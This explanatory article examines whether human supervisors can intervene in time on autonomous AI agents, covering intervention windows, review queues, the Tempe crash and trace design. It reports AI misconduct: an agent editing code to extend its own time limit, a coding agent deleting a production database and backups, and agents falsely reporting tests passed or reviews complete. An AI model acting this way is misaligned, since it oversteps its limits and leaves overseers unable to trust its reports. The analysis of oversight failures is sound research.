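# Human oversight of autonomous AI workflows: whether a supervisor outside the loop can intervene in time

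## Where the human stands in an automated workflow

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent can log into an account, edit files, run code or send money, and it continues until it completes the task or something stops it. The companies that sell agents and the organisations that use them usually name a person as the safeguard. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, quotes OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an "agent mode" for ChatGPT, which assured users that they were "always in control", that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and that they could interrupt it at any point. Human oversight means supervising a system so that someone can recognise its failures and deal with them. How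 much a supervisor can do depends a good deal on where they stand in the workflow and what has already happened by the time they look.

### How an agent works through a task

The work begins with a goal in ordinary language, such as "pay the invoices that fall due this week". A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps. To carry out a step, the model produces a tool call, a short structured instruction that names an operation and gives its details (create a payment, to this supplier, for this amount). The software around the model, called the harness, checks the call against the agent's permissions and passes it to the bank, database or website concerned. The harness then adds the result (a confirmation, an error message or a page of records) to the material the model works from, and the model produces the next step, which may depart from the original plan.

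An agent's loop is its cycle of acting, observing the result and revising the next step. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, find the loop's origins in early research systems such as ReAct, which alternated a model's written reasoning with actions and observations of their results. A run produces an output and normally a trace, which records the agent's steps, tool calls and results.

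Agents would be of little use if they couldn't revise their plans, because files go missing and websites change. But revising a plan can also lead an agent to take steps that nobody wanted. In 2024, Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, an agent for automating research, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for such differences between what the user asks for, what the model plans and what the agent does.

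A supervisor has a simpler job when the system gives only a single recommendation. If a program advises a bank clerk to refuse a loan, the clerk has one proposal to judge, and nothing happens until the clerk acts, though the clerk may still accept bad advice. With an agent, the user has handed over both the choice of procedure and the act itself, and the last step may depend on twenty earlier ones that nobody examined. Other arrangements fall between these two, and Zhu and Cai order them by delegated authority: a system may only recommend, it may take reversible actions after approval, or it may change things directly. The same model can work under any of these arrangements, because its permissions come from the harness and the institution that grants them. They do not depend on how capable the model is, so even a weak model can hold very broad credentials.

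### In the loop, on the loop, outside the loop

A human-in-the-loop workflow waits for a person's decision before it continues, while a human-on-the-loop workflow runs without waiting as a person monitors it and can interrupt. A person is outside the loop when they take no part in the agent's cycles and know about them only through reports, logs or alarms. Someone who watches a dashboard while the agent works and can stop it is therefore both on the loop and outside it.

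The idea is much older than AI agents. Engineers who studied automated plants and aircraft called it supervisory control. *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) credits the concept, along with a scale of ten levels of automation, to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describes operators who set a computer's initial conditions, monitor it and adjust it from time to time, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and effectors. Its examples include power plants and modern aircraft. A pilot, for instance, chooses an altitude, and the autopilot holds it by continuously measuring and correcting. The report's contributors called themselves "neophytes" at designing systems in which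 a person "nominally directs and oversees" what a computer controls.

Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The supervisor must notice a problem and diagnose it before intervening, and all three steps must fit into the intervention window, the time between the first available sign of a harmful action and when its effect becomes irreversible.

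Debates about weapons made the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" familiar. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) forecast aircraft that could observe, evaluate and act within micro- or nanoseconds. It also forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions (the passage appears in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*). Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined three classes of weapon. In-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons select targets and use force under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input. The report counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited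 that the human was effectively out of the loop, a qualification that applies equally well to software agents.

The US military uses other categories. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons are designed to let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the first class roughly to "in the loop" and the second to "on the loop". The match is imperfect because the Pentagon's definition of supervision includes a deadline, while the usual definition of "on the loop" mentions only the ability to override. US policy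 does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often cite it as if it did. A 2026 White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Where the human stands can depend as much on orders and habits as on engineering. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which is in-the-loop practice.

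In machine learning, people are also said to be "in the loop" when they help build a model, for instance by labelling examples or correcting answers. Their judgement shapes the model, but they may not be present when it acts. A vendor who developed a payments agent with "humans in the loop" may have made a better agent and still have left nobody able to stop a payment.

A diagram of the workflow will not settle the matter either. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) consider an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A diagram can show the inspector as a separate check on the line, or show both as a single system with a human in its loop. The inspector rejects the same products either way. Manheim and Homewood think the choice affects how an organisation manages the system, but they want a substantive argument that the supervision works.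 When a person's job is merely to approve a predetermined computer decision, they see a "veneer" of human oversight on an automated process.

### What a supervisor needs

Passi and Singh set out four conditions of effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- **Observation:** the ability to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final output.
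- **Control:** the power to direct the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools and data, requiring confirmation of some actions and forbidding others.
- **Timely intervention:** pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down the agent before its errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other conditions, since a pause button is of little use to a person who cannot tell what the agent has done. However, builders of the systems that Passi and Singh observed put most of their effort into intervention, sometimes into control, and less into knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

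One case shows what a supervisor can miss without observing the run. In a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. The team found only by reviewing the run that the agent had used one fly as a proxy for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but another might have produced a wrong answer.

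The fieldwork covers a single laboratory, and its team examined runs afterwards instead of watching agents continuously. It is therefore better evidence that each condition matters than of how often supervisors in other workplaces lack it. Zhu and Cai, who reviewed a much wider technical literature, similarly consider it a mistake to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They note that approval prompts can be too technical, arrive after the meaningful decision, or come so often that people stop reading them (approval fatigue).

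Even a supervisor who meets all four conditions may make no difference to the result. An intervention is meaningful when it rests on an informed judgement and comes early enough to change the outcome. Comparing the workflow with and without the supervisor shows whether the supervisor prevents harm without stopping too much good work. The comparison has to include the good work stopped because anyone can prevent every error by stopping everything. The Pentagon's directive similarly defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it explicitly rules out the interpretation that the safest weapon is one that never engages.

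### An example: the agent that pays suppliers

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent takes 400 consequential actions a day, all of them payments, and 1 in 200 is wrong, which makes 2 wrong payments on an average day. The company can recall a payment for 30 minutes; after that the money is gone. Zhu and Cai give the formula for repeated work: if each action succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* actions in a row succeed with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Here 0.995<sup>400</sup> is about 0.13, so even with an error rate of half a percent, the company gets through a day without a wrong payment only about once a week.

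Now add a supervisor who stops a share *d* of the wrong payments in time and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. If a wrong payment costs the company *L* and a wrongly stopped one costs *c*, the supervisor is worth

2*dL* − 398*fc*

on an average day, before wages. The result is positive only if *d*/*f* is greater than 199*c*/*L*. With a loss of €2,000 for a wrong payment and €20 for a late one, the supervisor must be about twice as likely to stop a wrong payment as a right one. That is not a demanding standard, but a supervisor with no information fails it. Someone who stops payments at random has *d* equal to *f*, and would help only if a wrong payment cost more than 199 times as much as a stopped one, in which case the company should switch the agent off. Someone who approves everything scores exactly zero.

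Suppose the agent makes two errors today. It uses new bank details that a fraudster emailed in the name of a real supplier, and it pays both copies of an invoice that another supplier sent twice under slightly different numbers. The company could place a person at any of four points.

| The person's task | What the person sees | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The agent's proposed steps and rules, before it starts | The rules for all 400 payments |
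| Approving one payment | The supplier, amount, account number and invoice | That payment, before any money moves |
| Watching a dashboard | Payments already released, totals and alerts | Payments less than 30 minutes old, and all later ones |
| Auditing afterwards | The full trace and the bank statement | The rules for tomorrow |

The person who approves the plan has the most power to change the workflow but the least evidence to go on. They could require a phone call to the supplier whenever bank details change, which would catch the fraud, but they would have to think of this before the agent opens the email. Once they approve the plan, they are no longer in the loop, although the company may still describe the workflow as human-approved.

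Approving payments one by one lets a person see each error before it does damage. However, the fraudulent payment shows a familiar supplier and a plausible amount, and the reviewer has no reason to suspect the account number unless the screen marks it as new. The duplicate is even harder to spot because each of the two payments matches an invoice, and the error is visible only when they are compared. Zhu and Cai describe the general problem that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to a result nobody would have permitted.

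The duplicate may be easier to spot on a dashboard, for instance in a list of totals by supplier. If the agent spreads its work evenly over an eight-hour day, it releases a payment every 72 seconds, and about 25 payments can be recalled at any moment. A watcher who notices the duplicate after ten minutes can get the money back, but one who returns from a 40-minute meeting may see it too late.

The auditor has the best evidence, and can see from the trace that the new account number came from an email and from the ledger that one delivery was paid for twice. But if the agent stops work at five and the auditor starts at six, neither payment can be recalled. The honest supplier will probably refund the duplicate, but the money sent to the fraudster won't be returned. Manheim and Homewood would call the auditor's work oversight, because they use "control" only for operational measures before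 or during the run. The auditor can still write the rule about telephone calls, which will apply from the next day's first payment.

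## The time available for intervention

The company in the payments example can recall a payment for 30 minutes, but that doesn't give its supervisor 30 minutes to think. Someone has to notice the payment, a reviewer has to become free, the reviewer has to work out what happened, and the bank has to carry out the recall. An intervention can succeed only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>queue</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>effect</sub> < *W*

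Here *W* is the intervention window. The terms on the left are consecutive delays: from the first available sign of harm until someone notices it, then until a reviewer takes up the case, then until the reviewer decides, and then until the command takes effect. The condition follows from the definition of the window and needs no experimental support. A single long delay is enough to violate it, however fast the other steps are.

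The window for intervention opens at the first sign of a problem, whether or not anyone sees it. For the fraudulent payment, that sign is the change of bank details, which the agent may record hours before it pays. If the change happens at nine and the payment leaves at noon, the window runs from nine until half past twelve. A company that watches for changed account numbers therefore has three and a half hours to intervene, compared with 30 minutes if it watches only outgoing payments.

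How long a supervisor has to intervene depends on the systems the agent acts on. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that a customer who deleted the same data through the company's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and customers could not reverse it. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Even a more alert supervisor could not have caught the original deletion, but with the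 new delay, someone who reads the log the next morning can still reverse such a deletion.

### Why reversible steps can leave little time

Even if every step in a workflow can be reversed, a supervisor may have little time to intervene. Suppose that at 10:00 the payments agent merges the records of two suppliers with similar names. An accountant can separate them until midnight, when a new backup replaces the old one. At 10:02 the agent pays twelve invoices to the merged supplier, and the company can recall each payment until 10:32. Each step can be undone for at least half an hour. But if the accountant needs two minutes to enter each recall, all twelve take 24 minutes, so the accountant has to begin by 10:08. An accountant who thinks of the error only as a bad merger that can be fixed until midnight will miss that deadline.

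In general, let step *i* happen at time *t<sub>i</sub>*, let it stay reversible for a period *u<sub>i</sub>*, and let reversing it take *r<sub>i</sub>*. Someone who undoes a chain of *n* steps in reverse order must start no later than the earliest of the times

*t<sub>i</sub>* + *u<sub>i</sub>* − (*r<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>i+1</sub>* + … + *r<sub>n</sub>*)

Each further step makes the earlier ones more work to undo. Some steps also leave the supervisor unable to reverse earlier ones, for instance when a supplier ships goods because of a payment notice, or when a second agent copies a merged record into its own files.

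The agent can also take more steps while the reviewer reads. In *SARC*, which proposes an architecture for enforcing rules while an agent runs, Besanson (2026) says a typical call to a strong language model takes tens of seconds. An agent that takes a step every 20 seconds adds twelve steps during a four-minute review. Pausing the agent as soon as a case goes to a person prevents this if the pause command works, but it doesn't extend the deadlines on the steps the agent has already taken.

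### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat as the safeguard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
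|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from the bottom of the centre console, where her phone is |
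| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after | The operator brakes |

Most of these entries are recorded data, but the last moment for braking was calculated from braking tests of the car at the site.

The software took 4.4 seconds after detecting an object to recognise an emergency. It changed its classification of the pedestrian several times (vehicle, bicycle, unknown object) and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms and extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to take over if the danger was real. The alert therefore sounded almost two seconds after the operator's last chance to stop the car.

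About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had told the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. With that response time, even an earlier alert, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late. An alert at 5.6 seconds would have left her about half a second to spare, because full braking had to begin within 3.5 seconds of detection. But at 5.6 seconds the software had registered only a vehicle outside the car's path, and a car that sounded an alarm for every such object would sound it constantly.

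The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for its risk assessment, for poor supervision of its operators and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Both findings are consistent with the time available, which was enough for a driver already watching the road but too little for one who relied on the system's alert.

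### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured this kind of recall many times because drivers of cars with conditional automation can do something else until the car reaches its limits and requests a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the car's request until the driver's first conscious input, not until their hands return to the wheel. That input is usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

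A 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data published the same year on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers gave an average of only 1.14 seconds. Newer experiments give similar figures to the meta-analysis. Shahini and colleagues (2023) gave drivers 5, 8 or 10 seconds and measured mean takeover times of 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds. Wu and colleagues (2024) allowed between 3 and 15 seconds and found means between 2.07 and 3.47 seconds. People take somewhat longer when they have more time, so a fast response in an emergency partly reflects the urgency.

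The average takeover time is a poor basis for a deadline because the distribution has a long right tail, with a fair number of drivers needing much more time than the mean. Drivers must also complete the manoeuvre after their first input. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the takeover took 2.65 seconds, but the time researchers recommended giving drivers was on average six seconds longer than the takeover time. Seven seconds is a common allowance, yet one study that used it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. Too much notice also causes problems, since drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

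Knowing what is going on does not remove the delay either. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner, but their awareness added little to explaining when they made their first deliberate input. That input came later in drivers with less spare mental capacity.

These measurements are of driving, which is easier in one respect than supervising a software agent. A driver who looks up sees the road and already knows what the brake does, while a reviewer who opens a flagged payment has to read an invoice, an email and perhaps part of a trace before they can decide anything. That work more realistically takes minutes, and reviews that long begin to delay one another.

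### When reviews have to queue

A team cannot review more than its working hours allow. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on patent offices, courts and scientific journals, writes this as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available in that period. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but nobody has established how many minutes of real scrutiny a given reviewer can supply in a day.

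Suppose the payments company employs two reviewers, who each need four minutes per case on average, including any recall. Together they can handle at most 30 cases an hour. The agent makes 50 payments an hour, so some filter has to select which ones they review.

Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to company figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The company uses further automated filtering and AI summaries to select the 50. Reading all the flagged transcripts at four minutes each, which is surely too little for a long one, would take about 6,700 hours a week, the full working time of about 167 people.

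Hiring more reviewers may not keep up with a growing load. Naito shows that a load that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually overtakes any capacity that grows by a fixed amount. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns institutions that anyone can send work to. A company can decide how many agents to run, but the same calculation applies if it decides to run more each year.

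Having enough reviewer time in total does not guarantee that a reviewer is free when a case arrives. Besanson uses a standard model from queueing theory, the Erlang-C formula, to estimate the wait. Let λ be the average number of escalations per hour, μ the number of cases one reviewer can finish per hour, and *c* the number of reviewers. The share of the team's capacity in use is ρ = λ/(*c*μ), and the average wait before a review begins is

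*W<sub>q</sub>* = *P*<sub>wait</sub> / (*c*μ − λ)

*P*<sub>wait</sub> is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. With two reviewers it equals 2ρ²/(1 + ρ); for larger teams the expression is longer. The probability that a case waits longer than a time *t* is

*P*<sub>wait</sub> × e<sup>−(*c*μ − λ)*t*</sup>

In the example, *c* is 2 and μ is 15. Suppose that the filter flags a payment the moment it leaves and that the review takes four minutes. A reviewer must then start the review within 26 minutes to meet the 30-minute deadline.

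| Escalations per hour | Reviewers' time in use | Cases that have to wait | Mean wait | Cases that wait more than 26 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 53% | 3.2 minutes | 0.7% |
| 28 | 93% | 90% | 27 minutes | 38% |

Both teams satisfy Naito's condition, since even 28 cases of four minutes take only 112 of the 120 available minutes. Yet a 40% increase in escalations makes the mean wait more than eight times as long and a rare failure routine. This happens because the team's spare capacity for working off a backlog, *c*μ − λ, falls from ten cases an hour to two.

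Besanson regards escalation as ineffective if the mean wait is longer than the window. This test is too lenient. At 28 escalations an hour, the mean wait is 27 minutes and the window is 30, so the arrangement passes even though the supervisor gets to well over a third of the cases too late. As with drivers, the test should measure how many cases take longer than the window.

All the figures in the table come from a model with invented inputs. In the model, escalations follow a Poisson process, meaning they arrive at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Review times are also independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are long. Reviewers take cases in order of arrival, and the queue has run long enough for the average wait to stabilise. At 28 escalations an hour, this takes longer than a working day, so if a team started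 each morning with an empty queue, the average wait would be shorter than the table shows.

Waits can be longer than the model predicts because agents' errors tend to come in clusters. One corrupted supplier file, for example, can trigger twenty alerts at once. If the hour's 20 escalations all arrived together, the last five would on average wait more than 26 minutes for review, whereas almost none would wait that long in the model. Real workloads can jump suddenly too. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. The average rate of escalations may also change. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams whose agents escalate more often as defects and shortcuts pile up in the code, so a team that falls behind receives more cases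 per finished piece of work.

### What congestion does to scrutiny

The Erlang-C model also takes the length of a review as given. Real reviewers can shorten it, and a long queue gives them a reason to. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the probability π that it contains an error, and then chooses how long to check it. Checking reduces the risk of a missed error, which would cost *K*, but every minute also delays the cases behind it. The best policy is to check a draft only if π exceeds the threshold

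π* = θ / (κ*K*)

where θ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time and κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. A longer queue raises θ, because each minute of review now delays more people. The threshold rises with it, so the reviewer passes more drafts unread, and even the drafts above the threshold get less time than before.

In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common while drafts arrive at the same rate. Risky drafts take longer to check, so the queue lengthens, and the chance of error at which a draft gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error would have been checked before, but now goes through unchecked. The reviewer in this model never tires or loses concentration, and skips these drafts only to make sensible use of scarce time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also includes a decline in attention from frequent requests,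 which would make oversight worse still.

This too is a model with illustrative parameters, but a measurement from patent examination is consistent with it. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. A manager who sees a stable queue and short waits may therefore be supervising a team that keeps up by reading less. In the Erlang-C model, cutting the payments reviews from four minutes to three would reduce the mean wait at 28 cases an hour from 27 minutes to under three, but the waiting times would not show what the reviewers had stopped checking.

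### Denial by default

A company can add reviewers or use better filters to send them fewer cases, but some cases will still run out of time, so the system needs a default. Besanson's rule, from May 2026, is that an action counts as denied if no reviewer can answer within the window. In the paper's worked example, an agent has to wait for a procurement manager's decision before placing a purchase order of €50,000 or more. If the manager doesn't answer within 600 seconds, the order does not go out. Besanson argues that letting the action proceed when nobody answers would remove human oversight whenever the reviewers are overloaded.

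The cost of this design rule depends on the queue. In the payments example the money has already left, so denial means an automatic recall just before the 30 minutes are up. That would affect about one payment a day at 20 escalations an hour, and about 85 at 28 an hour. With the earlier figures of €2,000 for a wrong payment and €20 for a late one, recalling unreviewed payments saves money if more than about 1 in 100 of them is wrong. If the filter catches both of the day's wrong payments, they are 1 in 80 of the 160 escalations at 20 an hour, and the rule saves money. At 28 an hour they are 1 in 112 of the 224 escalations, and the rule costs slightly more than it saves. An overloaded team with an indiscriminate filter will therefore find the rule expensive and be tempted to drop it when its reviewers are missing the most cases.

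Holding actions back until someone answers also slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that around 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent idle, waiting for human input. They expect competition to push companies to remove these waits by letting AI make the decisions too.

The rule also assumes that refusing an action leaves things in a safe state. An unsent purchase order harms nobody for a day or two, but a car at 44 mph has no such state, because doing nothing means driving on. Uber's software kept driving for one second while it waited for the operator. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 and gradually removed the delay. It also changed the software to brake in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the impact.

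## What the supervisor can see

The four-minute review in the payments example depends on the reviewer being able to find out in that time what the agent did. A supervisor outside the loop can learn this only from records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records that a coding agent leaves: the plan it states, the log of its tool calls, and the final report it writes for the user. The harness logs each call as it passes through, so the agent has no influence on the log's wording. The language model generates the plan and the final report, and neither has to match what happened.

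### What a trace contains and leaves out

For the fraudulent payment, a good trace would contain the email the agent opened, the tool call that changed the supplier's account number, the call that created the payment and the bank's confirmation. A reviewer could work backwards from the payment to the email. But the trace would not record that nobody phoned the supplier, because it records only actions.

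In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 people using Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two participants noticed, one of them because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

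A trace can also be wrong about what the agent did. In another task, the log showed three items added to an online shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held two. Much of Magentic-UI's trace is text that describes the agent's actions, whereas a bank's confirmation comes from the system that moved the money. A reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of entry apart will trust both equally.

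Passi and Singh found the records scattered across plans, action traces, tool calls, memory and the model's context. Even with all of these, users often could not tell why an agent had chosen a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy halfway through.

### Logs, summaries and explanations

The trouble with a full log is its length. Passi and Singh take their example from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which studied a team of five agents called Magentic-One. One agent plans and directs the others, which write code, run code, read files and browse the web. The researchers gave the team a simple question: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two are farthest apart from west to east? The correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu. The agents gave a wrong answer after exchanging 90 messages, which filled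 7,230 words in the raw log. They also gave a wrong answer to a question about a baseball player's statistics, which took 71 messages and 6,368 words.

At 240 words a minute, reading the longer log takes half an hour, which is all the time the payments company has to recall a payment. Epperson and colleagues picked these two questions because the agents consistently failed them, so the runs don't show how often agents err. The log's length seems ordinary, though. Developers interviewed for the study said a single task produced 50 to more than 100 messages, which the developers saved to a text file and read afterwards.

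A reader with enough time can find information in a log that no other record contains. The fruit-fly analysis described earlier used one fly to represent the group. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the wrong method was visible only in the steps of the run. The team had time to read them because it was testing agents and nothing was waiting for the answer.

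Summaries are quicker to read than full logs, but they leave out almost everything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, and the agent's final report made four claims about them. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. That figure somewhat overstates the loss, because the method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" counts as a single edit even if there were ten. But when a language model tried to list the types of action in the log from the final report alone, it also scored low, averaging 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reports on work that developers later had to correct were hardly less complete than the rest, so a supervisor can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that the work needs correcting.

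The claims that remain in the summary may be false. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, although the log showed that it had only searched through the test files and had not run any tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users objected. Of these, 69% overstated how far the agent had succeeded, which is what a supervisor reads the report to find out. Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

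Agents also misreport how much they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve current models to review sets of files with planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final response or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates will be lower in easier work. Still, all the files fitted into the models' working context, and an agent could have avoided the false claim by saying what it had skipped.

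An agent's explanation of its reasoning may be coherent and still have little to do with what led to the action. Some builders offer the model's step-by-step account, known as its chain of thought, as a way to review a run. Passi and Singh consider it a poor substitute for an audit because such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a related pattern in final reports. When an agent followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its report resembled the log. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the original plan. The comparison covers only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running code, and shows nothing about intent. It still suggests that reports are a poorer guide to runs in which the agent improvised, which a supervisor has most reason to check.

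*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who aimed for efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Test results have an advantage over the agent's own account because they come from running the code, but tests cover only what somebody thought to test. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes 500 software changes made for a benchmark of monitoring tools. The changes altered the software's documented behaviour, but every existing test still passed. One of them changed a scoring rule to accept similar answers instead of requiring an exact match.

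### Does a clearer trace help people find errors?

After the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design a better trace. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart of sensible steps can make an answer look sound even when the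 agent carried out one of the steps badly.

The final study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size *g* (95% interval) |
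|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of the results, which makes seconds, percentages and ratings comparable. For the time and confidence figures in the table, the formula is

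*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>old</sub>) / *s*

where the *M*s are the two averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation and *J* is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. The new interface saved 41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67 before the correction and −0.65 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.65 means that the average person with the new interface was faster than about 74% of people with the old one.

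The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. Overall accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. Participants who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right when they used the new interface.

A likely reason is the green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers prepared these by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met received a tick. The ticks looked like an independent check to a participant scanning the list.

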